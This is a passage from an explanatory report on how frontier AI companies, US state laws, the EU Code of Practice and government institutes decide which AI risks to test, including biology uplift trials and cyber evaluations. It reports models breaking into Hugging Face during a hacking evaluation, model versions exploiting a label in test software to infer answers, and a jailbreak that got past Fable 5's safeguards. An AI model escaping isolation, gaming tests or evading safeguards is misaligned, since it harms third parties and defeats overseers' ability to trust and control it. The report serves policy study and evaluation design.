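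Framing better explains the companies' decisions about persuasion. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both have the money and staff to run experiments with human participants, and OpenAI's old framework had committed it to evaluating persuasion. Yet within five months, OpenAI dropped the risk and Google DeepMind added it. Different ideas of what counts as a severe harm can explain this, but a shortage of tests can't. The three companies also classify nuclear weapons differently, although they all face the same classified information. Google DeepMind includes them in a tracked domain, OpenAI leaves them to research, and Anthropic's thresholds mention only chemical and biological weapons. So whether a risk counts as measurable also depends partly on how a company draws its categories.

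Companies also borrow from one another. OpenAI says that Meta's framework partly informed OpenAI's five criteria, and that its own reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's. Such borrowing could make companies' lists converge on a few risks even if no company had independently concluded that those were the worst. European law has also led OpenAI to address manipulation again, in a separate compliance document called the *Frontier Governance Framework*.

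Incidents can prompt labs to add tests faster than any of these other factors. OpenAI introduced the alignment evaluations that can now block internal use of Astra after its models had broken into another company, not because of the five criteria or a new measurement technique. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from late September 2026, describes a framework to codify the company's new practices as still in progress.

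## How laws and public institutes change the list

Companies wrote their first frontier safety frameworks voluntarily. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish one and follow it. New York's version of this requirement takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois's in January 2028. The EU has required providers of the most advanced models to assess systemic risks since August 2025. Each of these rules defines the harms it covers, and a company can leave other risks untested without breaking the rule.

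### The American definition

California's SB 53, whose text appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of a database of AI legislation, is about "catastrophic risk". This is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will play a significant part in a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or that causes over $1 billion in property damage or loss. The model must also do one of three things:

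- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

Under SB 53's definition, help with a biological weapon counts even if a person directs every step, but a cyberattack counts only if the model acts without meaningful oversight. On a literal reading, this excludes a billion-dollar hack in which a criminal closely supervises an AI assistant. A company that tested only for what the law covers would measure how far a model can carry a cyberattack on its own, and could skip measuring how much it helps a human hacker.

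The words "single incident" exclude much more. In the earlier office-assistant example, 5,000 conversations a week went badly wrong. Those conversations would not count, no matter how many people they hurt, because they are separate incidents and the model did none of the three listed things.

SB 53 also excludes information that people can already get, in much the same form, from a source other than a foundation model (a general-purpose model such as those behind chatbots). A company therefore can't excuse its model by saying a rival's chatbot gives the same answer. This makes the legal baseline for an uplift test closer to Google DeepMind's world without generative AI than to Meta's focus on what a model would uniquely enable.

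SB 53 turns its definition of catastrophic risk into a testing duty indirectly, without prescribing any particular test. A large developer must publish a framework describing how it sets and assesses thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and it must comply with that framework. When it releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results and the involvement of outside evaluators. It must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from using its models internally, and it may not make materially false or misleading statements about any of this. California can therefore penalise a company for not running a biology test that the company chose itself. A company can make compliance easier by promising less in its framework, but it must publish a justification within 30 days of any material change.

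These duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue whose models took more than 10^26 computing operations to train. An earlier draft, described in a California State Assembly analysis, had a threshold of 100 people and required third-party audits from 2030. The final law lowered the threshold and dropped the audit requirement.

Whether OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face break-in depends on how the law defines a "critical safety incident". Developers must report these incidents to California within 15 days, but loss of control over a model qualifies only if it causes death or bodily injury, and nobody was reported hurt in the break-in. It could still qualify if the models deceived OpenAI to get around its controls, in a way that demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk, and outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour. The last condition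 is probably met, because OpenAI's evaluation was designed to elicit hacking rather than deception. The others would need evidence about what the models did to OpenAI rather than to Hugging Face.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act now uses California's definition almost word for word. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original in December 2025 but complained that it lacked specificity, and on 27 March 2026 she signed amendments that aligned it with SB 53, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amended act requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours, compared with California's 15 days, and gives a new office in the Department of Financial Services broad rulemaking power. That office might eventually specify tests, whereas California's emergency office has no comparable general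 power to do so.

The amendments also removed an audit requirement. Davis Wright Tremaine's earlier summary, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), lists an annual independent audit of each large developer's safety protocols. By July 2026, Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) had described Illinois as the first state to mandate one.

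Illinois's SB 315 copies that definition of catastrophic risk. From 1 January 2028, a large developer must also hire an independent auditor every year. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. The auditor gets unredacted documents, then reports on whether the developer has substantially complied with the act, where it deviated, and how well its internal controls work. The developer has 30 days to publish a redacted version of the report. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) adds that the auditor must have technical expertise in frontier-model safety. Latham & Watkins expect such auditors to be scarce, because financial auditors mostly lack that expertise and AI safety researchers mostly lack audit experience.

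The audit examines the company, and the auditor doesn't have to test the model. An auditor could discover that a developer promised a biology experiment and never ran it. But if the developer's framework doesn't include a test for manipulation, the auditor can't report the missing test as a deviation, because the act doesn't require one either.

### The EU's four named risks

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) reproduces the AI Act's definition of systemic risk, which sets no casualty threshold. The risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either through the models' reach or through actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Finally, it must be able to spread at scale through the businesses and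 products that depend on the model.

A determined reader could fit almost any harm into that, so the Code adds a short list. As CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, summarises it, companies must always assess four risks:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear:** enabling attacks or accidents, for instance by making weapons easier to develop or more destructive.
- **Loss of control:** people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
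- **Cyber offence:** enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including by lowering the barriers for attackers.
- **Harmful manipulation:** enabling the strategic distortion of behaviour or beliefs, by targeting large populations or high-stakes decision-makers with persuasion, deception or personalised messages.

The Code's definition of cyber risk covers hacking done under human supervision, which SB 53 leaves out. The Code also has a manipulation category, which none of the three state laws has.

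Companies must also compile a list of possible risks beyond the Code's four, drawing on examples such as major accidents, public mental health, discrimination, economic security and concentration of power, and then decide for themselves which are systemic. The Code includes speed and irreversibility among the features that contribute to a systemic risk, but requires neither. Under OpenAI's fifth criterion, by contrast, a slow harm with a feasible remedy can't become a Tracked Category. The Code lists unreliability only as a possible source of systemic risk, and the EU has separate rules for AI in high-risk uses.

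*Safety & Security Chapter*, Future of Life Institute's unofficial copy of the relevant part of the Code, sets out what a company must do for each systemic risk it identifies, including the four named ones. The company must write scenarios, run state-of-the-art evaluations, estimate the probability and severity of harm, and monitor the model after release. Its testers must draw out at least as much ability from the model as the relevant attackers could. The evaluations must include open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour, and outside evaluators must normally conduct tests too. The company may proceed only if it judges the risk acceptable. To judge the four named risks, it must define measurable tiers based on capabilities, including at least one that the model has not reached. It can omit the tiers for a risk it added itself if they don't suit that risk.

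The Code is voluntary, and following it does not conclusively prove compliance with the AI Act, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*. Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed it, while X signed only the safety and security chapter and Meta did not sign. Companies that don't sign still have to meet the AI Act's obligations.

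Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand access to a model for evaluation, require safeguards, have a model withdrawn, or fine its provider up to 3% of global annual turnover. For a company with $10 billion in turnover, the maximum fine would be $300 million, compared with $1 million for a first violation in California, New York or Illinois. The Commission says it will try technical discussions with companies first.

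### OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework

OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May to explain how it meets these legal requirements. The company says its Preparedness Framework is still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. It therefore has two public lists of risks, and comparing them shows fairly directly what the law changed.

The most obvious change is a lower threshold for harm. The Preparedness Framework covers risks of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in losses. The new document covers risks of severe harm "including" more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage or losses from a single incident. The dollar figure is at least a hundred times lower. The new threshold is close to that of California's SB 53, but SB 53 also counts serious injuries. An attack that killed 10 people and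 badly injured 200 would meet California's threshold but not OpenAI's, though the word "including" leaves OpenAI room to cover it.

The four categories match the Code's list, and OpenAI seems to have drawn some definitions from both laws. Its definition of loss of control, for example, combines being unable to direct, modify or shut down a model, which comes from the Code, with a list of crimes from California's law. OpenAI defines three capability tiers for biological and chemical weapons and for hacking. The upper two biological tiers repeat the Preparedness Framework's High and Critical thresholds almost exactly, so the law mainly added documentation there rather than a new test.

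OpenAI dropped persuasion from its tracked risks in April 2025, but the new framework restores the category as manipulation, which covers influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory. It publishes no tiers for this category and estimates the probability and severity of harm only for the other three. It argues that monitoring after release may address these risks better than evaluating a model beforehand.

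This argument has some merit. An influence operation depends on fake accounts, distribution and money, and testing a model can't reveal any of these. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar point about phishing emails. But the Code requires monitoring and model evaluations for each named risk, as well as measurable tiers. OpenAI's public document doesn't show how the company meets these requirements for manipulation. That document is only a summary for EU purposes, and signatories must give their full frameworks to the EU's AI Office, so OpenAI may have tiers that it hasn't published.

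OpenAI treats nuclear weapons similarly. It includes them in the legal category but again cites the secrecy around them, and its two upper tiers mention only biological and chemical threats. The Code allows for this secrecy by including "proxy evaluations for classified materials" among its examples of evaluation methods, meaning safe substitutes for questions that testers can't openly ask. Secrecy alone therefore doesn't rule out a test, though a proxy would be imperfect, like all the others described earlier.

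### How Anthropic and Google DeepMind comply

Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025 to meet SB 53. Anthropic says it covers cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; and the risks of AI sabotage and loss of control. None of the four thresholds in the company's current Responsible Scaling Policy, which is voluntary, is about cyberattacks. Anthropic's announcement of the framework does not mention manipulation. SB 53 gives Anthropic no reason to mention it, but the Code, which Anthropic has signed, does.

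Google DeepMind needed less adjustment, because its voluntary framework already covers all four of the Code's subjects and it had built manipulation tests with human participants. It added manipulation to that framework in September 2025, two months after the EU published the final Code. The company attributed that version of the framework to lessons from earlier versions and work with experts in industry, academia and government, which leaves open whether the Code prompted the addition.

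Even if the Code led Google DeepMind to list manipulation, it had not yet had that effect on many other companies. Of the twelve company policies that METR compared in December 2025, only Google DeepMind's and NVIDIA's listed manipulation or persuasion. OpenAI's 2026 document suggests that a legal list can get a risk added to a company's framework fairly quickly. Such a list doesn't guarantee that the risk will be tested as well as hacking or biology.

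### The British and American institutes

Governments also influence the list by running tests themselves. The Code's chairs note, in a statement published with the Future of Life Institute copy, that Britain's AI Security Institute has no regulation to enforce. Its US counterpart also tested unreleased models only by agreement with their developers until the American release controls of 2026.

The British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. In the announcement, it emphasised chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and created a team on criminal misuse with the Home Office. It also said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The original 2023 remit had included harms to society alongside dangerous capabilities and loss of control.

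The institute kept testing the same subjects after its name changed. Its published results from May 2024 already focused on chemistry and biology, hacking, autonomous agents and safeguards. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 covered these subjects too, and added persuasion and people's emotional reliance on chatbots. In April 2026 it published a hacking evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which completed a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network in 3 of 10 attempts.

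One of the institute's largest experiments after the change of name tested political persuasion. Its researchers and university colleagues had nearly 77,000 British adults talk with 19 language models about 707 political issues, and published the results in *Science* in December 2025. Training the models to be more persuasive increased their effect by up to 51%, and prompting increased it by up to 27%. The more persuasive versions also tended to make less accurate claims. The results weaken the case for leaving manipulation to monitoring, because they show that a developer's training choices make a large difference to how persuasive a model is and that testers can measure this before release. The experiment did not measure the chance of a stolen election.

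The American institute changed more than the British one. In late 2024, as the US AI Safety Institute, it worked with the British institute to test Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, mainly for their abilities in biology, hacking and software development. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The department kept cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons in its remit as "demonstrable" risks. It also directed CAISI to compare American and foreign AI, look for backdoors and malign influence in adversaries' systems, and oppose burdensome foreign regulation of American technology.

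CAISI's September 2025 evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek reflects the new remit. It compared them with American models on performance, cost, security and adoption. With a common jailbreak (a prompt designed to defeat refusals), DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI also tested for misleading Chinese government narratives, which DeepSeek's models repeated four times as often as the American ones. In 2026 it estimated that the capabilities of a newer DeepSeek model, V4 Pro, were about eight months behind the American frontier.

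The jailbreak figures come from ordinary safeguard tests, which someone worried about criminals would want for a model from any country. The narrative test exists because the threat model now includes a rival country whose models Americans might adopt. A federal institute runs this test of political influence, although US state laws on frontier AI don't cover manipulation. The test measures what a model repeats but not how many readers would believe it.

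### China's wider list

A national cybersecurity standards committee published the first version of China's *AI Safety Governance Framework* in September 2024 and version 2.0 a year later. The framework groups risks into defects in the technology itself (such as bias, unreliable output and poisoned training data), dangers in how people use it (such as cyberattacks and access to weapons knowledge), and wider consequences (such as lost jobs, emotional dependence on chatbots and loss of human control). It sets no minimum number of deaths, and instead suggests grading risks by a system's capability, the setting in which people use it and how widely they use it.

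The framework therefore combines weapon, agent, infrastructure and product concerns in one official document, along with the slow social harms that the American definitions exclude. However, it is guidance, and it lists concerns without setting out a testing programme. The committee's 2024 standard for public chatbots is closer to a testing programme. It requires a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, including political content, discrimination and violations of commercial rights, and at least 90% of the sampled answers must be acceptable. Because this result is an average over many kinds of bad answer, it would be a poor way to find out whether a model could help a skilled group make a pathogen.

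| Document | Harm bar | Named risks | Tests required | Risks not named |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California SB 53 and New York RAISE Act | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident | Mass-casualty weapons; unsupervised cyberattacks and crimes; evading control | Whatever the developer's own framework promises | Manipulation, bias, unreliability, lost jobs |
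| Illinois SB 315 | The same | The same | The same, plus a yearly compliance audit from 2028 | The same |
| EU Code of Practice | Significant impact on the EU market; no figure | Mass-casualty weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; harmful manipulation | State-of-the-art evaluations of each, normally with outside evaluators | Bias, mental health and infrastructure are only examples to consider |
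| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage in one incident | The Code's four | Evaluations; for manipulation, a preference for monitoring after release | Bias, unreliability, lost jobs |
| China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 | None | Technical defects; harmful uses; effects on society, including loss of control | None binding; recommends grading risks | Few, because the categories are so broad |

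### Whether a legal list should be short

With a short list, a company knows what it has to do and a prosecutor knows what to look for. California's attorney general can compare a published framework with a developer's actual tests much more easily than prove that a chatbot has damaged democracy. The three states use nearly the same text, so Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the result a de facto national standard, and a developer can run one testing programme for all three.

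Good tests also take time, and the Code describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most risks and methods. Its wider set of examples contains about a dozen groups of risks, so one team testing them in turn would need about 240 business days, roughly a working year. Several teams could work in parallel, but there are few qualified testers, and spreading them over a dozen subjects might make each test weaker than if they covered only a few.

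A narrow frontier law can leave other harms to other laws. Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* contrasts the RAISE Act with the many state laws on bias, discrimination and consumer deception. Anthropic's June 2026 proposal for federal legislation is also narrow. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*, it names biological weapons, large-scale discovery of cyber vulnerabilities, loss of control and automated AI research. The proposal would let federal law displace state law only within that field, leaving other state laws and private claims intact (Anthropic, 2026).

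That division of labour works only if the other laws remain in force. The Trump administration has directed federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that it considers too burdensome, and has called for Congress to override them. If these efforts removed the laws on bias and deception but left a catastrophic-risk statute in place, the short list would make up most of what the law covers.

SB 53 defines the size of the harm, "more than 50 people", much more precisely than the evidence that a model could cause it. No test before release measures deaths, and the law leaves companies to decide which score on which proxy task makes such an incident foreseeable.

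The more serious objection is that a list shapes where companies put their effort. A legal deadline gives managers a reason to staff one test before another, and OpenAI's new framework follows the Code's categories closely. Tests for risks that lawmakers leave out therefore have to share whatever time remains. The Code's compromise seems better than a closed list because it makes companies test four risks properly and also search for others. Its weakness is that the company decides whether any other risk it finds is systemic.

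Lawmakers could revisit the definition of catastrophic risk, but the law's yearly review does not cover it. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates every year, starting by 1 January 2027, only on which models and developers the law applies to.

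## Treating AI as a weapon and testing for misuse

Biological weapons are on nearly every list of risks described so far, and cyberattacks are on most. The usual threat model for both is a person who wants to cause harm and gets help from a model. A misuse test is meant to measure that help. Testers choose an attacker and a comparison, find a way around the model's refusals, run automated tests, and then, if the scores are worrying, pay for slower studies with experts or volunteers. The evidence for biology is very different from the evidence for hacking, mainly because testers can't let anyone make a real pathogen but can let a model attack real software in an isolated environment, though the Hugging Face break-in showed that isolation can fail.

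### Choosing the attacker and the comparison

Companies choose which attacker to plan for when they write their capability thresholds. The table gives the thresholds for weapons and hacking from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. A zero-day exploit is a working attack on a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about.

| Threshold | What the model must be able to do | Stated comparison |
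| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, biological and chemical, High | Give "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables novices to create known threats | Unlimited access to the tools of 2021 |
| OpenAI, biological and chemical, Critical | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the whole process of making a regulated or new biological one without human intervention | None |
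| OpenAI, cyber, High | Remove "existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | None |
| OpenAI, cyber, Critical | Find and build working zero-day exploits of every severity, with no human help, in "many hardened real-world critical systems", or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a high-level goal | None |
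| Anthropic, known chemical and biological weapons | "Significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds to obtain and use weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage | None |
| Anthropic, new chemical and biological weapons | "Functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit | A world with only the best AI models of 2023 |

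OpenAI's novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background, so both companies start from roughly the same person, someone with a science degree and no special skill. Anthropic's well-resourced team is much more capable, with millions of dollars and help from recent PhDs from leading programmes, but it has none of the few hundred specialists in the world who could design the weapon. The weapon would have to be capable of causing an event at least as bad as COVID-19.

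ChatGPT didn't exist in 2021, whereas people in 2023 could use GPT-4. Help that GPT-4 could already give therefore counts towards OpenAI's High threshold but not towards Anthropic's threshold for new weapons. Using a fixed date also lets testers detect small increases in risk that add up over many releases, which they could miss by comparing each model only with the previous one. If ten releases in a row each raised an attacker's chance of success by a tenth, every one would look harmless beside its predecessor, but the last would leave the attacker about 2.6 times as likely to succeed as at the start (1.1^10). Testers can't give volunteers the internet of 2021, so they give the comparison group today's internet and block the chatbots.

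OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold describes what the model can do alone or when given only a goal, and it doesn't specify an attacker. This makes it easier to test, since evaluators don't have to recruit novices, but it also makes it less clear whether the model is being treated as a weapon or as an agent.

### Automated tests and the problem of refusals

OpenAI's biology tests for GPT-6 Astra show how a company turns a threshold into scored tests. In Astra's system card, OpenAI says that one of the main obstacles for a novice is probably learning laboratory work, especially troubleshooting and tacit knowledge, the know-how people pick up in the lab and rarely write down. OpenAI therefore tests Astra with four sets of questions about those skills and compares its scores with those of PhD-level scientists.

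Astra's safety training makes it refuse many of these questions, which could hide a dangerous model's knowledge. OpenAI therefore counts refusals as correct answers, which gives a conservative upper limit on the model's knowledge.

| Test | Expert benchmark | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 322 virology troubleshooting questions | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
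| 108 questions on errors in published protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| 60 questions on tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| 156 questions on errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

On the 60 tacit-knowledge questions, Astra got 38 right, and OpenAI credited it with another 16 that it had refused or not fully answered. The adjustment increased the number of tests on which Astra passed the expert benchmark from two to three out of four.

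OpenAI concluded that it should treat Astra as High "precautionarily", and added that laboratory studies might eventually change this. That level of confidence seems right, because the questions measure what the model knows, while the threshold is about what a novice could do with its help. Written questions are also an odd way to measure tacit knowledge, which people struggle to write down. Two of the tests may be too easy for current models to be very informative, and OpenAI is considering retiring them.

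For the Critical level, OpenAI also tested a version of Astra trained without the usual refusals. The model had to predict the results of laboratory experiments, most of them unpublished, as a rough proxy for designing something new. It did not reach the threshold on any of the four tests. But OpenAI says it had difficulty setting thresholds for three of them and relied partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. It expects to change both the methods and the thresholds as it learns more.

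Automated tests can also go wrong for reasons unrelated to biology. In an older test that OpenAI is retiring, the model had to pick which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target, without being told how many were correct. Some intermediate versions of the model inferred from a label in the test's software that only one was correct. OpenAI noticed this when it read the transcripts, and would have missed it by looking only at the final score, since the finished Astra scored 0%.

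### Uplift studies with volunteers

Human trials address the threshold question more directly, but "uplift" is a loose word for what they measure. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids it as a main technical term because it doesn't specify the study's design, the quantity being estimated or even the direction of the effect. Two studies published in February 2026 show how much this matters. Both gave novices the leading models of mid-2025 and called the comparison uplift, but one found a fourfold improvement and the other found no significant difference.

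The null result came from a laboratory study, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The study recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and AI models and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without their safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests. Over eight weeks, participants worked through tasks that modelled the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a safe stand-in. They had objectives and an equipped laboratory but no instructions. Researchers who judged the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

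Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five without it (6.6%). The ratio of the success rates was 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the result is compatible both with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters and with AI more than doubling it. With so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds. By the standard formula, a trial would need about 320 people per group, roughly four times as many as took part, for an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%.

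The AI group may have had a smaller benefit. In that group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the others, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. A larger share of the AI group also reached each of 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model after the fact, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. So the trial is reasonable evidence that those models didn't provide a very large uplift, but poor evidence that they provided none.

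The trial's results also surprised experts and experienced forecasters, who had predicted success rates of 27% with AI and 12% without. Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with AI came to think the models were less helpful, while those without AI increasingly believed that the models would have helped them. Both groups rated YouTube the most useful resource.

The fourfold result came from a study done entirely on computers, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026). In it, 57 novices answered difficult biology questions or solved biological problems with code, spending up to 13 hours on the longest tasks. Ten had non-scientific backgrounds and alternated between working with and without AI. The other 47 had scientific backgrounds and did the coding tasks either with AI or without it. Participants were 4.16 times as accurate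 with AI as without it (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Those using AI also beat experts on three of the four question sets that had an expert score.

This study has more weaknesses than the laboratory trial. Only ten people did most of the question sets, everyone knew which condition they were in, and a few found some of the questions online. The experts also had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. But these problems can't easily explain a fourfold difference. Zhang and colleagues also found that the models often scored higher alone than the novices did using them.

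The simplest way to reconcile the two studies is that they measured different parts of the same process. Getting a correct answer on a screen completes most of a written task but only a small part of a laboratory one. Research by Britain's AI Security Institute, cited by CSIS, fits this explanation. Non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, but CSIS points out that the research measured protocol writing, not production. Earlier laboratory studies can't settle the question because, according to Hong and colleagues, they were short, had ten or fewer participants, or both. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot funded by Los Alamos National Laboratory, was one of these.

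A novice may also be unable to tell a good answer from a bad one. In the laboratory trial, models often suggested the wrong materials, and the AI group requested materials sooner but was no more likely to request the right ones. A biologist might have spotted the errors. As METR (2026) notes in a post by one of the trial's authors, OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, so the models did not lack knowledge in general.

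Even a precise uplift figure would not measure risk. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters thought that if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely. They evidently expected other obstacles to reduce the effect substantially. The trial left out two large ones, obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory.

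Laboratory trials are also slow. OpenAI said on 7 August 2026 that Astra might be critically dangerous in cybersecurity, and released it 27 days later. An eight-week trial would not have fitted in that time, and Hong and colleagues published six months after theirs ended. Such trials are the best evidence about novices, but they will nearly always describe models that companies have already replaced. Companies will have to keep basing release decisions on question sets and use occasional trials to check how much those scores exaggerate.

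### How OpenAI judged Astra's hacking ability

Hacking tests require much less of this inference from proxy to harm, because a model that breaks into a well-protected browser during a test has carried out the dangerous act rather than a proxy for it.

According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a few days of internal tests and expert assessments led the company to conclude in early August that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. It had rated earlier models High. OpenAI then tightened security, monitored all of Astra's work as an agent, and paused some of that work. Uncertainty alone was enough to trigger these controls, as it is under Google DeepMind's rule on stealth.

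On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI said that it now believed Astra met the threshold. It gave three main pieces of evidence:

- **A public benchmark.** Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen the answers in training.
- **A fresh version of that benchmark.** OpenAI built a new set from 20 serious flaws, disclosed between June and August 2026, in the engine that runs web-page code in Google's Chrome browser. Astra succeeded far more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used much less computation. It also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.
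- **Expert-led tests.** Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It combined them into attacks that took control of the computer.

The two unreported flaws are the most convincing evidence, because a model can't memorise a flaw that nobody has published. However, the threshold refers to "many" critical systems, and OpenAI describes tests of only browser software and one operating system. The final decision must therefore have rested partly on expert judgement or on results that OpenAI kept private. Leaning towards the higher rating was sensible, because a false alarm causes weeks of delay, whereas underrating the model could give anyone with an account a powerful hacking tool.

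Under the framework, when a model is Critical, OpenAI will halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. In practice, OpenAI paused only some of its work. It stopped certain training runs for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident and held back some larger runs for longer. It restarted a large one on 28 August, four days before it announced that Astra was Critical. OpenAI presumably thinks its new controls met the requirement by then, but outsiders can't check because the framework didn't define a standard for Critical safeguards in advance.

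Before release, OpenAI also tested Astra's safeguards against attempts to trick the model into helping with cyberattacks. Astra refused 91.5% of these requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but attackers can try more than once. If every attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, ten attempts would succeed at least once about 59% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI's other safeguards, including filters and account checks, would catch some of them. OpenAI also limited Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers, and planned to give defenders access later through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

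### The American release controls of June 2026

In June 2026, the US government began to treat model releases as a national security matter. An executive order that month called for a voluntary framework to give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement, but *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) argues that the government has created a licensing system in practice. Its two examples are OpenAI's GPT-5.6, whose release the company initially limited at the government's request, and what happened to Anthropic.

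On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company had to disable both models for every customer to comply. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the directive as an escalation in the use of export controls and advises developers to consider whether they need to check users' nationality.

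According to Anthropic, the letter gave no specific details of the security concern, but the company understood the concern to be a jailbreak of Fable 5. In a later statement quoted by MLex (2026), Anthropic traced the directive to a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around the model's safeguards. The government lifted the controls at the end of June. Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Fable 5 was back online by 1 July. The government at first cleared Mythos 5 only for American organisations.

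Anthropic didn't deny that someone had bypassed a safeguard. It said the technique was essentially to ask the model to read a particular set of code and fix its flaws. It also said that the flaws in the demonstration were minor and already known, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without any bypass. Before launch, government and private testers had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of forbidden abilities. Anthropic argued that if a narrow jailbreak justified a recall, no frontier company could release anything.

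The disagreement was therefore about which measurement should count. A successful bypass is a failed safeguard test, while uplift depends on whether the bypass gives an attacker anything new. Anthropic argued that it gave nothing beyond what other models offered. This argument seems strong on the evidence Anthropic describes, although outsiders have only its account of that evidence. But if every company may judge its model against the others', no single release ever adds much, and the standard drops across the industry. Fixed baselines like OpenAI's or Anthropic's own exist to prevent this.

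Export controls were also a crude tool for the threat because they sort users by nationality, which has little to do with whether somebody is attacking a network or repairing one. Anthropic says it supports giving government the power to block unsafe releases, provided that a law sets out a transparent process based on technical facts.

### Whether to restrict access or strengthen defences

Narayanan and Kapoor think that treating AI as a weapon leads people to put both tests and defences in the wrong place. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they break a phishing attack into steps: scan social media, pick out employees who have revealed personal details, write each of them a message, and use the passwords they give away. None of the requests made to the model has to look malicious. Giving the model enough personal information to judge each user's intentions would create a new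 security risk, because attackers could steal that information.

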